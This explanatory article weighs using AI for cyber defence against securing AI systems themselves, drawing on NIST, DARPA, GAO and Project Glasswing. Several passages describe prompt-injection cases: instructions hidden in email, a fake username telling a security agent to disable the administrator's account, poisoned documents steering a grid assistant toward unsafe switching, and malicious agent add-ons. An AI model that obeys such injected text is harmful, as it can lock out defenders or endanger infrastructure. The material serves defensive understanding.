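# Securing AI Systems and Making Them Reliable, Alongside Using AI for Defence

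## Using AI to defend systems and securing AI systems themselves

AI for defence means using artificial intelligence (AI) to protect other systems, for example by finding flaws in software, detecting intruders on a network or repairing faulty code. Security of AI means protecting an AI system itself (its data, model, software and permissions) against people who try to steal, corrupt or mislead it. "Defence" here mostly means defence against cyber attack, not military activity in general.

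Using AI for defence and securing AI systems compete for the same specialists and research budgets. As power, water, transport, health care and finance come to depend on AI, people in the field disagree about how much effort should go into making AI systems secure and reliable. Some would use AI for defence first, since attackers already use it. Others would give AI's own security and reliability equal priority. A third group would rather spend on ordinary security measures, manual fallbacks and tight limits on what any AI system may access or control.

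A hospital might buy an AI tool to watch its network for intruders. The tool protects the hospital, including its patient records, appointment systems, and the scanners and pumps on its wards. The adversary is anyone who wants to get in, perhaps a criminal gang seeking a ransom, and may neither know nor care that the hospital runs AI. The tool succeeds if it flags intrusions early enough for someone to stop them, without overwhelming the staff with false alarms. Analysts can measure most of this, including the minutes from alarm to containment and, once they come to light, the intrusions that the tool missed.

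Protecting the tool itself is a separate job that covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the data behind them, the network feeds that the model monitors, and the permissions that let it cut a machine off from the network. An attacker may want to make the model ignore certain traffic or disconnect the wrong machine, or may want a copy of the model. The attacker may not have to break into anything in the ordinary sense, because AI systems take in outside material as part of their normal work and that material can carry the attack. For example, a language model that summarises email has to process messages from strangers. A stranger can hide instructions in a message, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user, which security researchers call prompt injection.

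Success is also harder to measure, because it consists of attacks that failed or were not worth the attacker's effort, and a year without incidents may only mean that nobody tried.

### Origin of the distinction

Researchers first encountered the problem of securing AI in security tools that used machine learning, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. These tools learned from the traffic that passed through them, so an adversary could use that traffic to mistrain them. "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", a 2006 paper by Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classified attacks by whether the attacker tampers with training or only probes a finished model, whether the target is one particular input or a broad class of them, and whether the attack gets hostile material through or makes the filter block so much legitimate material that its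 owner switches it off. The paper also derived a lower bound on the effort an attacker would need to shift a simple anomaly detector. Its examples were mostly security products. By March 2019, when the US National Academies held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity, companies had put machine learning into many other products, and participants discussed the weaknesses of AI systems in general alongside the use of AI for cyber defence and cyber attack.

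### NIST's Secure, Defend and Thwart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which lists the outcomes an organisation's security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI and divides the subject into three focus areas.

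"Secure" covers the security of the AI systems an organisation uses, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. Examples range from restaurants using AI to forecast demand to power grids using it to balance loads. Megas and colleagues treat AI separately from other software because its behaviour is harder to predict, verify and diagnose, and because some weaknesses lie in the model or its training data, where they are difficult to fix.

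Defend refers to using AI for defence. Security teams receive far more alerts than they can examine, and AI can separate real threats from noise, rank them and suggest what to do during an attack. Some teams are experimenting with groups of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) that look for attacks together and check one another's work.

Thwart concerns attackers who use AI. They can fake a colleague's voice or face in a phishing message, generate malware that existing scanners do not recognise, or have agents run an attack from reconnaissance to data collection. Defenders can counter them without using AI, for example by training staff to doubt a familiar voice on the telephone. Thwart therefore adds urgency to Secure and Defend more than it adds a third research task. Faster attackers are a reason to give defenders AI soon, and they can also attack AI systems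 faster.

Megas and colleagues write that each of the three focus areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart, enables the other two. For instance, AI-enabled defences work better when the organisation has secured its AI systems well, which is plausible. The draft also proposes priority ratings for the framework's 106 outcomes, from 1 (most urgent) to 3, separately for each focus area. Knowing which services the organisation depends on gets a 1 under Secure, a 2 under Defend and a 3 under Thwart, while understanding legal and contractual obligations gets a 3 under Secure and a 1 under Defend. A security manager can use these ratings to decide what to do first within Secure or within Defend, but not to decide how to divide a budget between them, such as where to put one more engineer. Megas and colleagues also call the rating a subjective exercise.

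The profile is also unfinished. What NIST published on 16 December 2025 was a preliminary draft, and NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. The comment period closed on 30 January, and three online working sessions followed in April and May. In November 2026 the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". (The "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write in place of "AI", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported.)

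### Reliability, security and robustness

Megas and colleagues confine the profile to cybersecurity, but much of what goes wrong with AI involves no attacker. Engineers use an older term, reliability, for the probability that a system does what it should for a stated time under stated conditions, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

A grid operator may use a model to forecast electricity demand and decide how many generators to have ready. If a public holiday falls during a heatwave unlike anything in the model's training data, the forecast may be far too low. The operator then schedules too few generators, and in the evening the control room has to cut power to several districts to keep the rest of the grid running. The same thing can happen in an ordinary hot week if someone alters the temperature feed so that the model receives figures for a mild day. The first error is a failure of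 reliability and the second a failure of security, but everything that follows the forecast is the same.

The difference lies in what an engineer can calculate beforehand and what has to happen afterwards. Suppose that one hourly forecast in 10,000 is dangerously wrong and that the errors are independent. If *p* is the chance of a bad forecast and *n* the number of forecasts, the reliability over the whole period is

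(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each hourly forecast has a 0.01% chance of being dangerous, the chance of getting through a year's 8,760 hours without a dangerous forecast is 0.9999^8,760, or about 42%. That is poor for a power grid, but the operator can plan for it by holding more generators in reserve or having a person check any forecast that looks odd. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can cause a dangerous forecast deliberately, on the hottest evening of the year if possible, and do it again the next day. Retraining the model on heatwave data may fix an accidental failure, but it won't fix a data feed that an attacker has altered. The operator has to find out who altered the feed and how.

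Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs differ from those seen in training, whether by chance or by an attacker's design. It overlaps with both reliability and security. A more robust model would have coped better with the heatwave, and it might also resist attacks that rely on unfamiliar inputs. But it would not have prevented the error caused by the false temperature reading. That reading indicated a mild day, which is a familiar input, and the model's forecast was correct for the temperature it was given. The defence against this is a second source of temperatures, which no improvement to the model could replace.

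In the first hours of an incident, the people in the control room may well not know whether they are dealing with an attack or a malfunction. NIST has begun to treat the two together. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Defensive AI can also fail in either way. An intrusion detector may miss an intruder because it has drifted or because an attacker has fooled it. Megas and colleagues list deliberate manipulation, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data) and hallucination (confident output that is false) among the things that can mislead defensive AI. They suggest human checks, and thresholds below which nobody should act on the output.

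### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

These failures do the most harm where many people depend on one service. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, defines critical infrastructure as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. It lists energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance as representative sectors.

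Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. Office information technology (IT) handles documents, payments and messages. Critical infrastructure sectors rely on the two to different degrees. A hospital uses IT for patient records and OT for infusion pumps, while a bank has little OT beyond its building controls.

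Office security practices are poorly suited to operational technology (OT). An IT department can install an update overnight, restart the machines, and restore a backup if the update goes wrong. A waterworks runs continuously, so its engineers may have to wait for planned maintenance before they can change or test anything. Its controllers may be decades old, designed on the assumption that nobody outside the plant could reach them. Mistakes can also damage equipment, and a backup can't repair a burnt-out transformer. Automatically disconnecting a suspicious computer makes sense in an office but is dangerous in a plant if that computer controls the pressure in a pipe.

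These conditions complicate both tasks. Even if AI finds a flaw in a controller's software within minutes, the plant must wait for its maintenance window to install the repair, so the defender gains less than the speed of discovery suggests. For securing AI, Thapa and colleagues describe a mismatch between research and practice. Researchers often test protective measures offline in a controlled environment, using a model they can inspect and an adversary with defined limits. Passing such a test doesn't show that a measure will work for an infrastructure operator, which has a vendor's model it cannot open, a mix of old and new equipment, incomplete measurements, and decisions that cannot wait.

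Newer, general-purpose models pose a further difficulty. Operators secured these environments assuming that equipment behaves within known bounds, control networks stay separate from the rest, and decisions proceed at human speed. Thapa and colleagues note that a model with variable output, hidden dependencies and automatic access to tools strains all of these assumptions, even before anybody attacks it.

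### A grid operator's AI assistant

Thapa and colleagues work through a scenario in which both tasks arise in the same control room. A company that runs a high-voltage transmission grid installs a vendor's assistant, built on a general-purpose AI model, to help sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. For each question, the assistant retrieves material from engineering manuals, past incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, equipment vendors' advisories and the company's internal procedures.

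The assistant is attractive as a defensive tool. If a vendor issues an advisory about a security flaw in a type of protective relay, the device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, the assistant can check the advisory against the layout notes and list the substations that have the relay. It can also find two old tickets that describe odd behaviour at one of those substations and put that substation at the top of the engineers' list. A person could do the same, but would need an afternoon and a good memory of old tickets.

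The assistant is useful because it draws on many documents and the engineers trust the result, and an attacker can exploit both. In the scenario, the adversary compromises a source that the assistant consults, a model update, or a channel that delivers documentation, and leaves the grid's control equipment alone. During a disturbance on the grid, the assistant then recommends a diagnostic step or a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator on duty is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some of the facts, and may accept the recommendation because it matches what appears to be the procedure.

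At this point, every component may still be working. The action may change protection settings, the assumptions behind the generation schedule, or just the order in which engineers look for faults, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools and automated workflows may pick up the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. Depending on how the attacker got in, a specialist would classify parts of the event as prompt injection, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from or draws on) or supply chain compromise. NIST (2026) released a new draft taxonomy of such attacks, with a focus on AI agents, in November. Thapa and colleagues consider such labels useful but insufficient, because they do not explain how one corrupted document becomes a problem for a whole grid. The researchers propose a five-part framework to trace that path.

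The scenario is hypothetical, so it does not show how often such an attack would be tried or would work. But each step is ordinary enough, and most do not require an attacker. Suppose a crew rewires a substation and nobody updates the layout notes. The assistant retrieves the old notes and recommends a switching action that was safe before the rewiring. The operator faces the same alarms, has the same few minutes to decide, and has no better reason to refuse the recommendation than in the attack.

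## The case for putting AI to work in defence first

People who would put AI to work in defence first accept that an attacker could mislead an assistant like the grid operator's, but they think the ordinary software that runs the rest of the company is a more pressing danger. Much of it contains mistakes that programmers made years ago and nobody has noticed. Attackers now have AI that can find those mistakes, and human defenders read code and alerts too slowly to keep up. They argue that each month without AI-driven defence leaves the old flaws open to anyone with a capable enough model.

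The US government has adopted this position. In March 2026 the White House held a meeting on AI in cyber defence, and the *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI-assisted attacks that "outpace traditional defenses" and a need to respond "at machine speed". In July the White House (2026) announced the launch of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that gathers reports of software flaws from government and industry and coordinates their repair. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, described it as "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain". In late November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems.

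AI companies make the same case. In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and more than 100 other organisations warned that AI could speed up attacks beyond defenders' ability to respond, with a surge possible within months, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this warning, as it has pitched a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and international government offices, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). That is a reason to check the warning against actual attacks, but not to dismiss it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank with no such product, similarly predicts that malicious actors will soon have models able to identify previously unseen flaws. It advises patching first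 and then setting up AI-enabled defences.

### Attacks that already use AI

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described two recent attacks in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In one, in February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

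In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory for testing malware. AI agents searched security research for new attack techniques, tested them against different security products and reported the results. The attackers could then refine their code until those products no longer detected it.

The June case is better evidence for AI-driven defence than the February one, because a defender whose products stay the same for months is at a disadvantage against someone who can practise attacks on them every night. In February, AI allowed an unskilled person to attack many targets, but a second login step, which requires no AI, would probably have protected the devices.

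AI has also made unusual equipment easier to attack. Many industrial controllers were once fairly safe because few people understood them, and learning about one took more effort than a single target was worth. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that it now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. The figure is rough, but with so little effort needed, an attacker might now find even a small waterworks worth targeting.

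The industrial security company Dragos reported that in January 2026 an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico, then used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to explore it. Claude identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial equipment, and the attacker then researched how to get into them. The model supplied knowledge of industrial systems that such an attacker would once have needed from an engineer.

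It remains unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each. It concludes that the subject has too many parts for a single answer. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* expects attackers to gain first. Supporters of AI-driven defence see that as a reason to hurry, because defenders' gains depend on how soon they adopt the tools.

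### How AI finds and repairs a flaw

The strongest practical argument for using AI in defence is that it can remove the flaws attackers need. For example, a program that opens image files might read the picture's size from a header at the start of the file, set aside that much memory, and copy the picture into it. If the file contains more data than its header states, and the program does not check, the copy runs past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is stored there. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The program may crash, or an attacker may be able to choose the extra data so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

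An AI repair system usually looks for such a flaw in two ways at once. A fuzzer, an older kind of tool, feeds the program millions of slightly altered files and watches for crashes. It is fast, but because it alters the files blindly, it may never produce the combination of values that triggers the fault. A language model reads the code. It may notice that a function uses the size in the header without checking it, then trace the code backwards to see whether a file from a stranger can reach that function. The model can also write starting files for the fuzzer that get past the program's early checks.

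At this point the flaw is only suspected, because another part of the program may already reject files with a false size. To confirm it, the system builds a version of the program that stops as soon as it touches memory outside the permitted area. The model writes a file intended to cause this, runs the program on it, and revises the file if nothing happens. If a file stops the program every time, a programmer can check that evidence in seconds. The system merges suspected flaws that have the same cause and sets aside those it can't reproduce. Some real flaws get lost here, because someone else could trigger a fault that the model failed to trigger.

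The next step is to write a patch. The crash happens in the copying function, but the mistake may be in the function that reads the header. A good patch adds the missing check there, so every later use of the size is safe. If a patch blocks only the file that caused the crash, an attacker can get round it by changing a few bytes.

The system then rebuilds the program and tests the patch. The bad file must no longer cause a fault, and ordinary images must still open, because a patch that rejected every image would pass the first test. The system also runs the project's existing tests and restarts the fuzzer around the repaired code to look for variants of the attack. But a patch can still break something that no test covers, which is one reason maintainers usually want to read it before they release it.

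### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to see whether machines could do all of this without human help. Its organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, and each team's system had to find and repair them. Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they knew how many there were, which nobody knows for ordinary software.

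DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. Between them, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems worked through 54 million lines of code, took an average of about 45 minutes to submit a patch, and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11.

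The systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or about 80%. Writing a patch was therefore not much harder for them than finding the flaw. If repairs lag far behind discoveries in practice, the cause is more likely to be what happens after someone writes a patch.

In some respects, the contest results make the systems look better than they are. The totals combine seven systems, none of which found everything, and the $152 is a cost per task rather than per repaired flaw. The systems also worked on source code that they could rebuild and test as often as they liked, whereas an engineer at a power station often has only the finished program, from a vendor who will not share the code. But the systems used models from mid-2025, and later models are much better at this work.

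### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which moved the same work from planted flaws to the software that people use. Anthropic did not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to dozens of other organisations that build or maintain important software.

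Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, had gone unnoticed for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. Supporters of AI-driven defence have old flaws like these in mind. Skilled people had searched for years without finding them, and an attacker with a similar model could have found them first.

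At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, which is partly to be expected because the model had only just discovered them. In May, the company gave more detailed figures for the open-source software it had scanned itself. The model had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587, or about 91%, as real, though they agreed with the severity rating in only 1,094 cases. Anthropic had by then reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%.

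That share was bound to rise, since many maintainers had had only a few weeks. But some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, because they needed time to design repairs. Many open-source projects depend on a handful of volunteers. Large companies can do better. Mozilla, for example, fixed in a single release 271 flaws that the model had found in Firefox. The difference seems to be the number of people available to review and release the repairs.

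### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A mathematical proof can show that a program has no flaws of a stated kind, which repairing flaws one by one cannot do. A test of the image program covers only the files that somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every file that meets its assumptions, including those that no attacker has thought of yet. Programmers have known how to write such proofs for decades, but the work usually took too long to be practical. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else), took 20 person-years.

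In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, shared code that programmers use to build larger programs (Anthropic, 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). A computer can check each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the claimed property false.

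A typical proof shows that a test program using one of the libraries cannot crash with a memory error, such as the buffer overflow in the image example, on any input up to a set size. The proof applies to programs that run on RISC-V, an open design for computer chips. It does not cover larger inputs, parts of the library that the test program never uses, or programs that run several tasks at once, where one task may change data while another is reading it.

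The proof also covers only memory errors. A library that checks passwords could be free of memory errors and still accept every password. For a pump controller, such a proof would rule out one important way of taking control of the device, but it would not show that the controller keeps the pressure in a pipe within safe limits. Someone would have to write that requirement down precisely and prove separately that the controller meets it.

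Supporters of AI-driven defence can fairly claim that 123 libraries is far more than anyone could have paid people to verify by the old methods. The work is also purely defensive, because an attacker gains nothing from a proof that a flaw does not exist. A tool that finds flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

### Earlier access for defenders

The same model can help both attackers and defenders, so some supporters want defenders to have it first. In June 2025, AI policy researchers proposed a strategy like this, called differential access. They argue that developers usually ask how someone might misuse a model's hacking skills and then restrict those skills for everyone. Attackers may still get similar skills by stealing a model, using a freely available one or building their own. A blanket restriction then leaves defenders worse equipped than attackers.

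The researchers propose that developers match access to risk. For weaker models, developers should promote use by defenders, for example with funding or early access. For more capable ones, they should check who the users are and monitor what they do. They should give the most dangerous models only to a few vetted organisations, chosen for how much depends on them and how safely they can handle the models.

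A small water company shows why both conditions matter. Thousands of people depend on it, but it may have no security staff and could not keep a powerful hacking tool safe. The researchers suggest giving the tool instead to someone who can protect many such companies, such as a software supplier or a security firm. They also suggest a service in which a government agency keeps the most capable system to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences.

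Project Glasswing applied a version of this strategy, but choosing which defenders got access proved awkward. Axios reported that at one point in 2026 the National Security Agency had access to Mythos Preview while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators protect themselves, did not. The White House was still negotiating over access. A head start for defenders is less useful if it excludes the agency that advises hospitals and water companies, and it lasts only until attackers have a comparable model.

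Gold Eagle is meant to spread the benefits more widely. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a law firm's analysis, lists the clearinghouse's tasks in order: coordinate software scanning so that organisations do not duplicate work, confirm the flaws, prioritise repairs, and distribute the patches. The June 2026 executive order behind it (Federal Register, 2026) also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

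So far there is little information by which to judge Gold Eagle. The White House announcement doesn't give the number of flaws found or fixed. SecurityWeek noted that the administration had not named the companies taking part, the AI models in use or the method for ranking flaws. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration also had not explained which agency runs the clearinghouse from day to day or how it protects sensitive data. That protection is important because a central list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be valuable to any attacker.

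### Limits of the defensive tools

Choosing a defensive tool is harder than the results so far might suggest. GAO convened experts from government, industry and academia, and found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. A hospital comparing two products therefore has little to go on besides the vendors' own figures. The experts also pointed to poor data, cost, a shortage of staff who understand AI, and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems. The tools also give attackers new ways to get in.

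Several of the 16 policy options that GAO lists, without recommending any particular one, would slow the tools down. One would require a person to authorise any consequential action that an AI system starts. Another would give critical security functions a fallback, such as fixed rules or a manual procedure, in case the AI fails or behaves unexpectedly. Supporters of AI-driven defence can accept most of these options for actions such as disconnecting a machine, where a mistake does immediate harm. A mistake does less harm when a model searches code for flaws, because a false report wastes a reviewer's time but does not cut off anyone's network.

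### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

The main objection to putting AI-driven defence first is that defenders were already finding flaws faster than they could fix them. In *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, Hsiao (2026) reported that analysts' central question the day after Gold Eagle's launch was whether the programme could get flaws fixed. SC Media pointed out that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. Project Glasswing's May update, which listed 75 repairs for 530 reported flaws, suggests that the analysts' concern was justified.

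The problem is worst in operational technology (OT), where patches have to wait for a maintenance period. Suppose that finding a flaw takes 30 days and writing a patch takes 14. If an office installs the patch in a day and a plant waits 180 days, the whole process takes 45 days in the office and 224 in the plant. If AI cuts the time to find the flaw and write the patch to one day in total, the office's time falls by 96%, to 2 days, but the plant's falls by only 19%, to 181 days. These figures are invented, but any long wait for installation has the same effect.

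Faster discovery may even make matters worse for the plant. A patch shows what the vendor changed, and therefore roughly where the flaw was. Experts told Alspach that attackers can use AI to analyse a patch for such clues. The office is safe within a day of the release, but the plant spends six months with a flaw that attackers can now work out, whereas before the discovery it was protected because nobody knew about the flaw.

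Supporters reply that this protection was already disappearing. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes AI-driven probes that find weak points far faster than any human analyst. They argue that if attackers are going to find a flaw anyway, the plant is better off learning about it from a vendor than through an attack. The strength of this argument depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they seldom do, many discoveries will expose plants that are slow to fix flaws to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody has a reliable figure for this overlap, although it should grow as both sides start using similar models on the same software.

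Supporters also argue that AI can shorten the later stages. It can write the patch along with the report, as the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did, so that a volunteer only has to review the fix. It can also help decide which of many flaws matter most. The experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but said that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

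For equipment that has to keep running, custom protection may be more useful than a patch. Wieczorek gave Alspach the example of a system of which only 12 exist in the world, some of them critical to a particular town. No company would develop a security product for 12 customers, but AI agents could make it affordable to design protection for each one. For a flawed controller, that might be a network filter that blocks the type of message that triggers the flaw. Engineers could often install the filter without touching the controller and leave it in place until the next maintenance period.

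Such a filter could stop a pump by blocking a legitimate command. The experts in Alspach's report therefore want the engineers who run the equipment to have a central role in deciding how to use AI there. Those engineers know which messages a pump must receive and what happens if one goes missing. But they are scarce, and AI that finds more flaws will give them more decisions to make.

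## The case for giving AI's own security and reliability equal priority

Another group of specialists agrees that defenders need AI, but objects to leaving AI's own weaknesses for later. An AI tool that guards a power station is one more piece of software in the power station, and it can break or fall to an attacker like the rest. This group would therefore give AI's security and reliability the same priority as its use in defence. The argument has four premises:

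1. AI is becoming part of the infrastructure that it is supposed to protect.
2. An AI defender with wide permissions is itself worth attacking.
3. AI systems fail even when nobody attacks them.
4. Safeguards cost less before operators build AI into their work than afterwards.

If all four premises are true, an operator who installs AI defences now and secures them later may replace one weakness with another, and pay more to fix it. But the premises do not quite show that AI's own security and reliability deserve equal priority, because two tasks can both be necessary without deserving equal effort. A hospital, for example, needs both surgeons and clean water but spends very different amounts on them.

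### The National Academies' 2026 consultation

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) considers the two tasks together. The National Academies published it in June as a "rapid expert consultation", a format that brings expert analysis to officials and companies quickly. The paper makes no formal recommendations. Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Paul England, formerly of Microsoft Research, and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote it and are responsible for its content.

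AI can be a tool of attack, a tool of defence or a target, and one system can be all three. An agent that installs patches on a company's servers is a defensive tool, but its access to every server makes it a target, and anyone who takes control of it can use it to attack them.

Bliss and colleagues expect attackers to gain first because AI can speed up their work more easily than defenders' work. An attacker needs only one way in, and AI can help them find flaws, write code to exploit them and deceive staff more quickly. Defenders have to protect everything, and it is harder to speed up checking alerts, coordinating several teams and installing repairs without breaking anything. Attackers can also tolerate more errors from AI. Only one person needs to fall for a thousand AI-written phishing messages, whereas nearly all of a thousand AI-made changes to a defender's network need to be right,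 because one bad change may stop a service.

Bliss and colleagues think the advantage could pass to defenders in the longer term. AI could continuously check a network, repair it and look for intruders, which most organisations now do only from time to time. It would work better with more information about the network, and defenders can get far more information about their own systems than an outsider can. Restricting access to the most capable models may give defenders time until then, but Bliss and colleagues doubt that the restrictions will hold for long, because similar models spread around the world.

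Bliss and colleagues support the equal-priority view in general terms, though they do not call the two tasks equal. They write that securing AI systems and using AI to secure other infrastructure "will be essential". The National Academies summary gives the specific reason that agents create new openings for attackers. Bliss and colleagues also see a need to consider "cybersecurity for AI alongside AI for cybersecurity", because AI tools deployed quickly may create new weaknesses in the systems meant to improve security. But they warn that without AI-enabled defences, critical infrastructure would face automated attacks on a scale that people could not handle.

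The National Academies publication also gives the two subjects unequal space, with a nine-page chapter on attack and defence and a three-page chapter on threats that arise from deploying AI. This probably reflects a division of labour. In April the National Academies had held a separate two-day meeting on securing AI systems at the request of the US National Science Foundation. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, reported that an issue paper on research priorities would follow.

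### AI inside the infrastructure it protects

The emphasis of US policy has shifted from assessing the risks of using AI in infrastructure to encouraging operators to adopt it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an executive order the previous year had directed the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to carry out such assessments. In July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan directed federal agencies and infrastructure providers to bring AI into their daily operations, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

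OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* mentions operators using AI in dashboards that help staff interpret data from industrial equipment, in systems that manage electrical load in real time and, more recently, in groups of agents that support decisions. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* adds tools that look for unusual behaviour on the grid or coordinate road traffic.

These examples show that operators use AI, but not that they depend on it. Staff can go back to reading the instruments if a dashboard fails, but if a model that adjusts the load every few seconds fails and nobody remembers how to do it by hand, the service may stop. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe in *Load-Bearing* how the first situation can turn into the second. They expect AI to gradually displace workers, leaving fewer people who could step in during a failure or reverse a decision.

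The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Load-Bearing* on 3 December 2026 after a year-long study. Its three authors had warned in 2024 about society's reliance on a handful of cloud computing companies, and they write that several large outages have since demonstrated the danger. They add that with AI the dependence runs both ways. A grid operator may need AI to manage the grid, while the AI needs electricity for its data centre, water for cooling and telecommunications to deliver its answers.

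In the worst case, a power failure disables the AI that engineers need to restore power. A short local failure should not do this, because data centres usually have batteries and generators, and a vendor can run the same model in several regions. But a regional blackout lasting days might disable it, especially if the blackout also cut the telecommunications links between the model and the control room.

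Kolasky, who once led CISA's centre for infrastructure risk, argues in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* that the resilience of the infrastructure behind AI should be treated as urgently as defence against AI-driven attacks. Running AI involves at least five existing infrastructure sectors: information technology, manufacturing, energy, telecommunications and water. In early 2025, developers in North America were building more than 5,200 megawatts of data centre capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

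The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) goes further and proposes that the government designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that this would open up federal resources for protecting models, data centres and specialised hardware, with CISA in the lead. The proposal assumes that many industries already rely on AI companies, so one attack could affect them all. That is plausible for companies with thousands of customers, but how far a failure would spread depends on how many of those customers could carry on without them.

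### An AI defender as a target

A security tool needs to see a lot of data and act quickly, and both abilities are useful to an attacker who can manipulate it. Suppose an AI agent reads a company's login records and can disable accounts. Anyone on the internet can add text to those records by trying to log in, because the system records whatever username they type. Instead of a username, an attacker might type a sentence saying that an intruder controls the administrator's account and that the agent should disable it at once. If the agent obeys, the attacker has locked out the person best placed to respond, without breaking into anything.

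This is prompt injection. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which concluded that it may be impossible to remove the problem entirely because a language model has no clear boundary between instructions and data. An ordinary login program treats a username as text to look up, even if it spells out a command. A language model receives both the username and its instructions as text and must distinguish them.

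Attackers can also get in through an agent's add-ons, small packages that let it do new tasks. According to FDD, 824 of about 10,700 add-ons in one marketplace (nearly 8%) were harmful and gave their makers access to whatever the agent could reach. A harmful add-on in the agent with the login records could therefore let an attacker lock people out, while one in an agent that can only read a calendar would expose only the calendar.

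The premise is also true of a lot of older software. Attackers have long targeted security and network-management products because these reach so many machines, and in the SolarWinds attack they used one supplier to get into many organisations. AI adds a way to redirect such a product with text alone. How often this works against a well-designed agent has to be measured, but an operator can reduce the damage without any advance in AI security by giving the agent fewer permissions. An agent that can only recommend disabling an account is a less attractive target than one that can disable it, but it is also slower, and speed is a large part of the reason for using AI.

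### Failure without an attacker

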